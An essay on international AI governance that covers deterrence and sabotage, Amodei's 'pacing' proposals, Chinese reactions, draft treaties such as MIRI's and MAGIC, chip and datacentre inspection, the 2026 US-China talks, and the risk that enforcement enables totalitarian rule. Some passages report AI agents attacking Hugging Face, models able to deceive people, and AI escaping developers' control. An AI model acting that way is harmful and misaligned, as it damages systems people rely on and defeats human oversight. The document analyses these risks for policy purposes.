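This also leaves out the danger that sabotage could start a war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, and they are not sure cyberattacks would be enough. A datacentre training a superintelligence might look much like one training a better chatbot. They think a government might take the risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But by then the government might have only weeks to decide.

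An attack is also easier to identify under nuclear deterrence. A government knows when a bomb has exploded on its territory, but the point at which AI research becomes a bid for dominance is a matter of opinion. Each side would have an incentive to set the threshold just above its own research and just below its rival's. Because sabotage is less likely to work against hidden or scattered datacentres, the threat of it might also push projects into secrecy, which makes a coup at home easier.

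Sabotage, like nuclear deterrence, would do almost nothing for people living under a dictatorship. A ruler could automate his police and censors long before his AI threatened anyone abroad, and other governments would have little reason to risk a war to stop him. Agreements that restrict only superintelligence wouldn't stop him either. Export controls could help a little more, because a regime needs chips for repression as well as for military power, but surveillance doesn't require the most advanced chips.

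### How Amodei's position changed

In January 2026, Amodei called himself a sceptic of most international cooperation on AI. The paper his company published in May supported safety talks with China but was mainly about how to stay ahead. In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that companies must improve AI capabilities more slowly.

Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which he took as a warning for the whole industry. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over a large part of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

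He also thinks extra time has become more useful. He believes the pause people proposed in 2023 made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and act independently, so researchers can learn from their failures. He thinks slowing down enough to gain a year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

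His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

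Amodei remained worried about China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he still wanted restrictions on chips and stronger protection against the theft and copying of models. In the example's terms, he raised his estimate of the risk of racing and left *L* unchanged. Someone who does this will want restraint more than before but will still refuse to hold back alone, which is roughly what he proposed.

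In November he repeated this combination in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He now wants laws that limit how fast AI can improve itself, and coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

The plan uses a lead much as Aschenbrenner suggested, as time to work on safety. Both proposals depend on the leader being willing to use it that way. When Amodei published his first essay, the heads of OpenAI and xAI endorsed it, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that the West can pace development without losing its lead because China is too far behind. If so, the main obstacle to the first two steps is in Washington rather than Beijing.

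Some critics doubt that Amodei is the right person to propose this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about the dangers of a commercial race, but notes that Anthropic is winning it and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence. A company that profits from a slowdown may still be right to want one. But Zvi's criticism also applies to countries, since a democracy that races to be the responsible leader gives its rivals a reason to go faster.

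### How the plan looks from China

Chinese commentators mostly treated Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold their country back. According to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*, the state-backed newspaper *Global Times* argued that the essay sounded reasonable about safety but was meant to curb Chinese AI. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University linked the essay to the commercial pressure that cheap Chinese models put on companies like Anthropic. The foreign ministry called for an "open, inclusive" approach and an end to "fear-mongering and confrontation".

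These statements are partly propaganda, and China has an obvious interest in ending export controls. But Amodei's wording made the criticism easy. In a letter to the *Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He suggests talking about what both sides stand to lose. He also cites research in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat, so the essay may also have made it harder to win public support for cooperation in democracies.

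Chinese officials and scientists have also called for caution. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car, which can't safely accelerate without working brakes, and warned against reckless competition between countries. In 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese researchers joined Western colleagues in calling for a ban on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. These statements don't commit China to anything, and Yao does not speak for the government, but they suggest that some people in China also fear losing control of AI.

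It is not clear that China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the public statements they would expect from such a race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story that China is racing has been promoted almost entirely by people associated with the United States. The American government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China. In 2025, however, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. A secret government project would also leave little public evidence.

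In a trust dilemma, misjudging whether the other side is racing is dangerous either way. If Americans wrongly believe that China is racing, they will race too, which will give China good reason to do the same. If they wrongly believe that China is holding back, China could win and they would have to live with the result. Inspections would help with both mistakes, whereas a larger American lead would help only with the second.

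The export controls may be the hardest point to settle, because China sees them as proof that safety is a pretext, while Amodei sees them as a condition for slowing down safely. The example assumed that both states valued mutual restraint at 8, but an agreement that froze an American lead might be worth only 6 to China. China would then prefer racing alone, which is worth 7 even with a 30% risk of disaster. To keep China in the agreement, the United States would probably have to offer it something in return. It could make a credible promise not to use its lead against the Chinese government, though the people who most fear Chinese tyranny would find this hardest to do. It could also offer China a share of the benefits of advanced AI.

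## What would an international agreement contain, and what have governments agreed?

The most detailed proposals for an international agreement come from people who mainly fear losing control of AI. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to control it. An agreement that achieved this would also stop a state from using superintelligence to dominate others. It would do much less to limit what governments do to their own people with the AI they already have.

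### A ban on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides the text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone.

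The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the basic calculations that chips perform. That is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Anyone using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models but train them only a little further. The draft would also ban research into better general-purpose AI and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues think the restrictions might have to last for decades.

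An Executive Council would run the agreement, at first with only the United States and China as members. It could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the Council's technical staff. Other countries could buy AI chips if they joined, but generally not if they stayed out. Scher and colleagues want almost every country to take part because they expect a partial pause to fail quickly. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

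Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead in AI. But American companies could keep running the large models they had already trained, while Chinese companies could no longer train equivalent ones. China might therefore ask for access to some of those models as a condition of joining.

A state that wanted to dominate the others would have to build superintelligence in secret or leave the agreement openly, as North Korea did when it withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. To make this harder, the MIRI draft calls for gathering AI chips in declared places, where other states could watch them and disable them if necessary.

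*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would start with their own laws and institutions, then build international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states. Only after that would researchers work towards powerful AI that stays under human control. ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, argued in a June 2026 essay for Persuasion that it is in no country's interest for anyone, itself included, to build a technology that could overpower its security forces.

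That is true of a superintelligence that nobody controls, but a ruler who believed that a superintelligence would obey him could have a very strong interest in building one. The chances of governments agreeing to a ban therefore depend heavily on whether they believe they would lose control. If someone found a way to make AI obedient, a dictator would no longer have the main reason to sign.

### One project for the whole world

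Governments could build advanced AI together instead of banning it everywhere. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on developing it. Governments would require cloud-computing companies to block large training runs outside the institution, and would check one another's enforcement. The suggested limit is again 10²⁴ FLOP.

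The consortium's facility would be one of the most secure on Earth, perhaps in a neutral place such as Singapore. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, and its scientists could go to prison for revealing secrets. They would start with models no more capable than existing ones and build stronger ones only if they could show that the new models were safe.

*Taking control* (2023) combines the consortium with a global cap on compute and argues that this would put dangerous AI under democratic oversight. But about half of the world's governments are autocratic, so an institution that gave every government a say would not be democratic in the usual sense. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) provides draft treaty language for the cap.

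A shared project would stop any one state from getting superintelligence first, but it could also supply dictatorships with AI they could not have built themselves. Hausenloy and colleagues want members to share the benefits equally. The benefits would probably begin with scientific advances such as new medicines. Later they could include general-purpose systems that automate much of the economy, so a dictator would no longer need his subjects' work. The consortium could attach conditions to what it shared, but dictatorships might then refuse to join. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible and which laws would enforce it.

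The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* combines several of these ideas. Low-risk AI would need no international regulation, and higher-risk AI would need a licence. Only an international laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures existed. A council would make political decisions, a separate agency would monitor compliance, and an adjudication body would settle disputes.

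### Prohibiting the tools of tyranny

Amodei's proposals target repression more directly than the MIRI draft, which restricts the AI systems that governments build. In his January essay, he calls for export controls and legal limits on AI surveillance. He also wants an international taboo on AI-enabled totalitarianism, and suggests that some uses of powerful AI for mass surveillance and propaganda should count as crimes against humanity.

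A taboo has no inspectors or council to enforce it, so it works through people, such as an engineer who refuses to build a system, a supplier who fears sanctions or a police chief who worries about standing trial. Automation would weaken it, because a ruler with machine police relies on fewer people who could feel shame or fear prosecution. He would still need engineers and suppliers, though, so a taboo established before he had automated everything could make his project slower and more expensive.

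Governments would also disagree about what the agreement covered. Hardly any government calls itself totalitarian, and the Chinese authorities described their campaign in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism. A specific rule, such as a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own population, would be easier to apply than a general condemnation of AI tyranny.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Who decides | How others would find out about a breach | What follows |
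|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research into stronger AI | United States and China, by consensus | Chip records, inspectors, spies and whistleblowers | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| ControlAI's plan, with details from Miotti's essay | Superintelligence | National governments at first, then international institutions | Chip supply chains and satellite images | Export controls and sanctions |
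| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | Advanced AI outside one facility | Member states together | Cloud companies' records and checks between members | Loss of access to chips |
| Amodei's taboo | Use of AI for totalitarian control | No single body | Probably leaks, journalists and human rights groups | Condemnation, possibly prosecution |

### How inspectors would look for cheating

Inspectors would probably start by counting chips, because a few companies dominate their production. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML makes a type of machine that TSMC needs. Inspectors could therefore register new chips at the factory and follow them to a datacentre. Under the MIRI draft, governments would have 120 days to find and declare every existing cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip that cost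 about $30,000 in 2025. They would update their declarations every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

Counting works less well for chips that companies have already sold. American prosecutors say smugglers diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, enough to buy about 80,000 H100s if all the money had been spent on chips. China also has a growing chip industry, which foreigners cannot track without China's cooperation.

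The second task is to find and inspect datacentres. Miotti points out that the largest use as much power as a small city, and that researchers used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are less sure about sites with 1,000, and think it may be quite difficult to find one with fewer than 100.

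The table shows what a hidden site could do, using their assumption that the chips run at half of maximum speed in a low-precision format. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundred times the draft's limit.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Low |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Good |
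| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Very high |

A small secret site could therefore break the limit fairly easily, but to go far beyond it, a government would need several years or a site that others could probably find. It could also spread the work over many small sites, so the draft bans research into training methods that make this easier.

Inspectors at a declared site would have to work out what the chips were doing. Training a model usually requires chips to exchange much more data than running one, so slow connections between chips could prevent people from training new models while still letting them use existing ones. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and repeat a sample of the declared work to check that it produced the same results. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

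Before a medium-sized training run, inspectors would read the code and check that it used only approved methods. They could also examine the model during training and stop the run if it showed worrying abilities. Inspectors would miss smaller runs, which need no approval, and improvements that come from running a finished model for longer on each question.

Better algorithms are probably the biggest problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years. That is below the draft's limit, and 100 hidden H100s could train it in seven weeks. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Miotti warns that monitoring may become impossible within a few years.

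Scher and colleagues wrote that inspectors could concentrate on training because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. A year later, Amodei said that AI was helping to build its successors, so the draft's assumption may already be weaker. If existing models can do a significant part of AI research, inspectors also have to monitor how people use them, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would be more intrusive and perhaps impossible.

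Inspectors would have to watch people to enforce the restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the most dangerous research. Officials could interview them, track where they worked and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Whistleblowers would have protected ways to report violations and could receive rewards.

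This is likely to work worst in police states, where it matters most. Under the draft, a researcher's own government could supervise the interviews, and few people would accuse such a government of cheating while one of its officials listened. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly built a bioweapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspectors, and Western governments learned the programme's full extent only after senior scientists began defecting in 1989. An agreement on AI would need to offer whistleblowers and their families a safe way out of the country.

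Using several methods together would make a secret project easier to detect. Suppose counting chips, searching for datacentres, monitoring training and questioning researchers each had a 30% chance of exposing one within a year. If the methods worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. But a totalitarian government could defeat several at once, because it controls customs records, the power company and scientists' passports.

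Inspectors also need permission to investigate suspicious sites. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council grants this by consensus, so the United States or China might be able to block an inspection on its own territory unless the final rules prevented it. However, each country would still have its own spies, and blocking an inspection would look suspicious.

### What a ruler could still do at home

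Limits on development would keep a ruler from getting the most powerful AI, such as a system that could plan a conquest or replace his whole administration, but he could still use existing AI on his own people. A limit on superintelligence would not have affected the policing platform in Xinjiang, which ran largely on simple rules, or the facial recognition that Chinese police bought, which was far less advanced than today's language models.

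Some parts of the MIRI draft would even protect this kind of use. It encourages research on specific applications, including robots for particular tasks, as long as the work does not lead towards superintelligence. Facial recognition would probably qualify, and so might a robot that guards prisoners. Inspectors would look only for forbidden training and research, so they would have no reason to object if a datacentre were used to read citizens' messages. The draft also allows lighter inspections at sites that are sensitive for national security, which could easily include a datacentre run by the secret police.

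A halt would still help people living under a dictatorship by stopping the tools of repression from getting much better. How much it would help depends on how dangerous existing AI is. If regimes still need human enforcers mainly because machines aren't capable enough to replace them, a halt could keep it that way for decades. But a halt would come too late if a regime only needs to read everyone's messages and frighten people into silence.

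Human rights law does cover domestic repression. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly, whatever technology a government uses to violate them. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. In 2022 the UN human rights office found that China's actions in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity, and the UN Human Rights Council then voted 19 to 17 not to debate the findings. China does not belong to the International Criminal Court and could veto a Security Council referral to the court. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights does not require governments to apply it to national security, and many governments would describe political surveillance as national security.

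Insisting on human rights could also make it harder to reach an agreement on superintelligence. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper based on a 2018 workshop, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues warn that China understands human rights differently from the West. They suggest looking for shared definitions of the social good that do not depend on individual rights. This might make China more willing to negotiate, but dissidents need individual rights most when their government claims to act for the good of society.

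The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is a more hopeful precedent. The Soviet Union accepted commitments on human rights as part of a deal in which the West recognised Europe's existing borders. Nobody could enforce these commitments, and the Soviet authorities imprisoned many of the people who tried to monitor them. But dissidents in several communist countries organised around the text. Historians disagree about how much this contributed to the fall of communist governments in 1989.

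Export rules limit domestic repression only indirectly. In 2019 the United States restricted sales to Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies because of their role in repression in Xinjiang, and the European Union can require a licence to export surveillance technology that a buyer might use for repression. These rules can deprive a regime of foreign parts and software, but they do little against a country that makes its own or can buy from China, which sells more surveillance AI abroad than any other country.

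Controls on the most advanced chips have a similar weakness. They may slow Chinese developers trying to build better AI, but they would not stop the police from running the models they already have. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Chinese companies can get licences for chips up to Nvidia's H200, but they are ordering few of them as China builds up its own supply. The US Commerce Department has also restricted their access to advanced chips in foreign datacentres.

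### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Diplomacy between the United States and China is still far from these proposals. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held talks on AI shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new limits, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026).

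The White House published the results late the next day. The two countries had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, soon said that the talks must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

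On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what the administration hoped to achieve at the next meeting, in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

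Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account was vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

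The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the US has not explained how much human involvement would be enough. An officer might have to confirm each strike, or only approve a whole operation and leave the rest to machines. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would cover far more, but neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it.

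Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes the announcement as a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China take the lead. Days earlier, at the summit in Shenzhen, he had said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

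As of late November 2026, none of these commitments limited how powerful an AI either country could build, or how either government could use AI on its own people. The incident channel might help if an AI system escaped its developers' control, but deliberate repression is not an accident that a government would report. The understanding on military decisions does not mention the police. The promise to keep AI under human control would not restrain a totalitarian state either, because an army of machines personally commanded by a dictator would be under human control.

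These steps could still lead to something stronger. Duettmann and colleagues recommend starting with concrete, lower-stakes issues, so that governments have habits and institutions to build on later. Scher and colleagues also suggest transparency and confidence-building measures before their full agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear forces. Governments may not have nine years to reach an agreement on AI if Miotti is right about how soon monitoring could become impossible.

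Some American politicians want to move much faster. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari then called for Congress to ban it before 2027. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

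## Could the agreement itself open the way to totalitarian rule?

An international authority would have to be very powerful to stop governments from building superintelligence. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan calls world government the most dangerous political development. A world government that turned totalitarian would escape his totalitarian dilemma, because no freer countries would remain to demoralise its future leaders.

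A world government would also have no rivals to overtake it if its economy and science stagnated. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help it survive, because officials can follow the rule "avoid all change" more easily than they can work out which changes are dangerous. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by such a government could not move somewhere else.

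Caplan expects a world government, if one ever forms, to begin democratically, but he fears that it might decay later. His main example of countries merging peacefully is the European Union. He also imagines governments tiring of negotiating environmental treaties one at a time and creating a global agency instead. Environmental rules affect most of the economy, so an agency with enough power to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. An AI agency could grow in the same way if most industries came to depend on AI.

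This growth is not inevitable. The International Atomic Energy Agency has existed since 1957 and still mostly inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Caplan also accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action. But in 2008 he wrote on Econlib that of all the threats in the book, including AI, only nuclear war gave him pause. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone could agree with him about world government and still want a treaty.

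### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world in which

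- states cannot watch people closely enough to prevent every serious crime
- no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake
- people and governments have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim it is true.

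To show why surveillance might be necessary, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A ban on nuclear physics would not keep the method secret for long, because someone would leak or rediscover it. Punishment would not deter everyone either. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the consequences, the world would have about 8,000 such people. To stop each of them beforehand, police would have to watch everybody.

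Bostrom describes what this might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI analyses the recordings. If it detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the video and can question the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

Other black balls would require an institution that could make all states comply with a ban. If a new weapon gave a big advantage to whichever state struck first, for example, watching ordinary citizens would do little to prevent a war. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence in this group, so his argument for near-total surveillance does not automatically apply to AI.

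Bostrom acknowledges that both remedies could be abused. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even an unused surveillance system creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. But the system would take years to build, and a black ball (a technology that by default destroys civilization) might come with only days of warning. Bostrom suggests that building a safer system in calm times could prevent governments from building a worse one in a panic. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers, and recommends starting with partial measures such as closer oversight of risky biology labs.

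Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Caplan would probably worry more about Bostrom's global institution than about the surveillance cameras, because he thinks better surveillance alone would do little to make a totalitarian regime last. In his view, the main threat to such a regime comes from secret doubters among its own leaders.

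### Watching chips or watching people

For now, enforcing an AI agreement would be much more like inspecting factories than making everyone wear a tag. The MIRI draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, far more than a household is likely to own, so few people would have their homes inspected. The draft's research restrictions are more intrusive, but they would affect few people. Even 80,000 researchers would be one in every 100,000 people on Earth.

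This could change as algorithms improve. The compute needed for training falls roughly threefold each year, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements made after the main training run add another threefold gain. The table shows how many H100s would be needed to train a dangerous model later, assuming that it takes 100,000 today and that training time stays the same.

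| Years from now | H100s needed if the requirement falls threefold a year | H100s needed if it falls ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 15 |
| 6 | 140 | Less than 1 |
| 8 | 15 | Less than 1 |
| 10 | 2 | Less than 1 |

A limit of 16 chips would stop working after about eight years in the slower case and four in the faster one. A few years later, one H100, which is only several times as powerful as a good gaming computer, would be enough to build superintelligence. Superintelligence would then resemble the easily made nuclear bomb in Bostrom's thought experiment, and inspectors who still relied on controlling hardware would have to look inside people's homes.

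These trends may not last that long. Training a dangerous model could require some minimum amount of compute, whatever the algorithm, and the gains made after training may not keep multiplying. An agreement could also slow the trend by restricting research. If the compute requirement fell by a factor of only 1.3 each year, the 16-chip limit would hold for about 33 years. The MIRI draft therefore proposes monitoring a small number of researchers, partly to avoid having to monitor everyone later. But ideas are harder to contain than chips, and Scher and colleagues say that the research restrictions may eventually expand.

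### How safeguards could fail

Some researchers want to fit AI chips with devices that report how people use the chips or enforce agreed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges that a global system for controlling compute would have significant potential for abuse. A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), suggests several ways to reduce that potential.

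One safeguard is for states to limit the agreement to genuine threats to international security and write protections against abuse into their laws or constitutions. This would give courts and critics a standard to point to. But governments can stretch the word "security" to cover almost anything, and a constitution offers little protection in a country whose courts obey the ruler.

The devices could also be limited to verification, so they could report violations but not stop a computation. An authority that only receives reports is much less dangerous than one that can switch off a country's computers. It is also weaker, because member states would have to respond to violations themselves. If they responded too slowly a few times, they might decide to give the authority more power.

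If the devices do enforce rules, any change could require approval from a range of states. This would make it hard for one government to use the system against its enemies. However, giving each state a veto would also protect bad rules. If states adopted an oppressive rule during a crisis, one government that benefited from it could block its repeal for decades.

The devices might also allow a certain amount of computation regardless of what the authority wanted. This would protect ordinary users and dissidents, but as algorithms improved, the guaranteed amount might become enough to train a dangerous AI. The authority would then have a good argument for reducing it.

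An expiry date would avoid the problem of repeal, since the agreement would end unless its members renewed it. But governments often renew emergency powers. The US Congress set many of the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It made most of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the rest until 2020. An expiry date could also restart the race, because each state would want to be ready to build superintelligence on the day the agreement ended.

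Public inspection reports would help outsiders notice if inspectors started looking for political opponents rather than forbidden training runs. But the reports help only if someone is willing and able to act on them. In March 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, but the United States invaded less than two weeks later. A captured authority could also publish false reports.

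Countries that can make their own chips would have another protection, because they could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without the devices. This would make the agreement less effective at preventing superintelligence, but it would help if the agreement became tyrannical. Most countries can't make advanced chips, so they would not have this option.

### Who could halt what?

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal aimed mainly at European governments, tries to solve this problem by giving several parties the power to stop AI projects. An international organisation would gather most of the world's most powerful AI chips into a few secure sites and coordinate the development of safe AI there. The organisation could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as building defences.

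| Who acts | What they could halt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | A member's access to the best models, then to all advanced models, then to general compute | Someone might capture the organisation |
| A large minority of members, perhaps 30% | AI development, or particular computers through remote off-switches | A hostile bloc could misuse the switches |
| A single state with suitable weapons | A datacentre, by attacking it | The attack could start a war |

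The proposal would put datacentres far from cities so that a missile strike on them would kill few people. States could launch such a strike without relying on the organisation, so they could still do so if someone captured it.

Suppose there were 100 members and any 30 could switch off a project. Two powers would have to persuade 69 others not to vote against a project to protect it. But 30 hostile governments could also switch off a harmless project, or threaten to do so to get what they wanted. About half of the world's governments are autocratic, so a bloc of autocracies could easily reach 30. If the threshold were 60, autocracies alone probably could not misuse the switches, but the two powers would need only 39 allies to protect their project. The number of members needed to stop a project and the number needed to protect it always add up to 101, so making one danger less likely makes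 the other more likely.

Votes may also matter less than physical control of the machines. Much of the world's compute would probably be in the United States and China. If the two countries colluded, the other members could use the off-switches, but American and Chinese engineers might find a way to disable them. The other members would then have to choose between giving in and attacking two nuclear powers. The proposal therefore protects much better against capture of the organisation than against collusion between its two strongest members.

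In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, so they would not have to outvote anyone. Scher and colleagues want few parties so that the Council can change the rules quickly. The main protection against abuse is that the two governments distrust each other. That distrust may well prevent them from ruling the world together, but they could remain rivals abroad and still agree to ignore each other's repression at home.

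The multi-sovereign plan would also monitor all interactions between AI systems and the outside world. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, often about private matters, so this monitoring is much closer to Bostrom's surveillance system than counting chips is. An off-switch would not help people whose conversations officials had already read. Bostrom suggests that several independent bodies should have to approve access to such data, and that officials should see only what they need. He thinks this may be technically possible but does not know how likely it is to work in practice.

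The plan's model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded in 1951. Its executive could decide quickly, but national ministers could restrain it and an assembly could dismiss it. The Community was also the first step towards the European Union, Caplan's main example of political unification. European institutions expanded far beyond coal and steel without becoming totalitarian, and Britain was able to leave in 2020. Leaving an organisation that controlled most of the world's compute could be much harder.

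### Power without an agreement

Refusing an agreement would not necessarily keep power divided. Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper that a breakthrough in a field such as AI might let one country or bloc subjugate the rest. Caplan thinks modern communications make it highly implausible that the first country to make such a breakthrough could keep a monopoly on it for long enough to subjugate the others. In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom also raised the possibility that a democratic world government might protect people from global totalitarianism better than the present system does.

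If Caplan is right, a world without an agreement would probably keep the independent states he considers essential. But if AI research sped up so much that a lead of months became decisive, the race could end with the single world power he fears. The winner, whether a state or a company, would not have agreed to any vetoes, inspections or expiry date. The sociologist James Hughes, who has supported world government since the 1970s, argues more generally in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (2008) that anarchy has risks too.

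*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers a way to divide power without a world authority. It recommends spreading datacentres and the chip supply chain across democracies and giving many parties access to the best AI. This conflicts with plans to gather chips where inspectors can watch them. Gathering chips makes cheating harder but gives more power to anyone who captures the sites.

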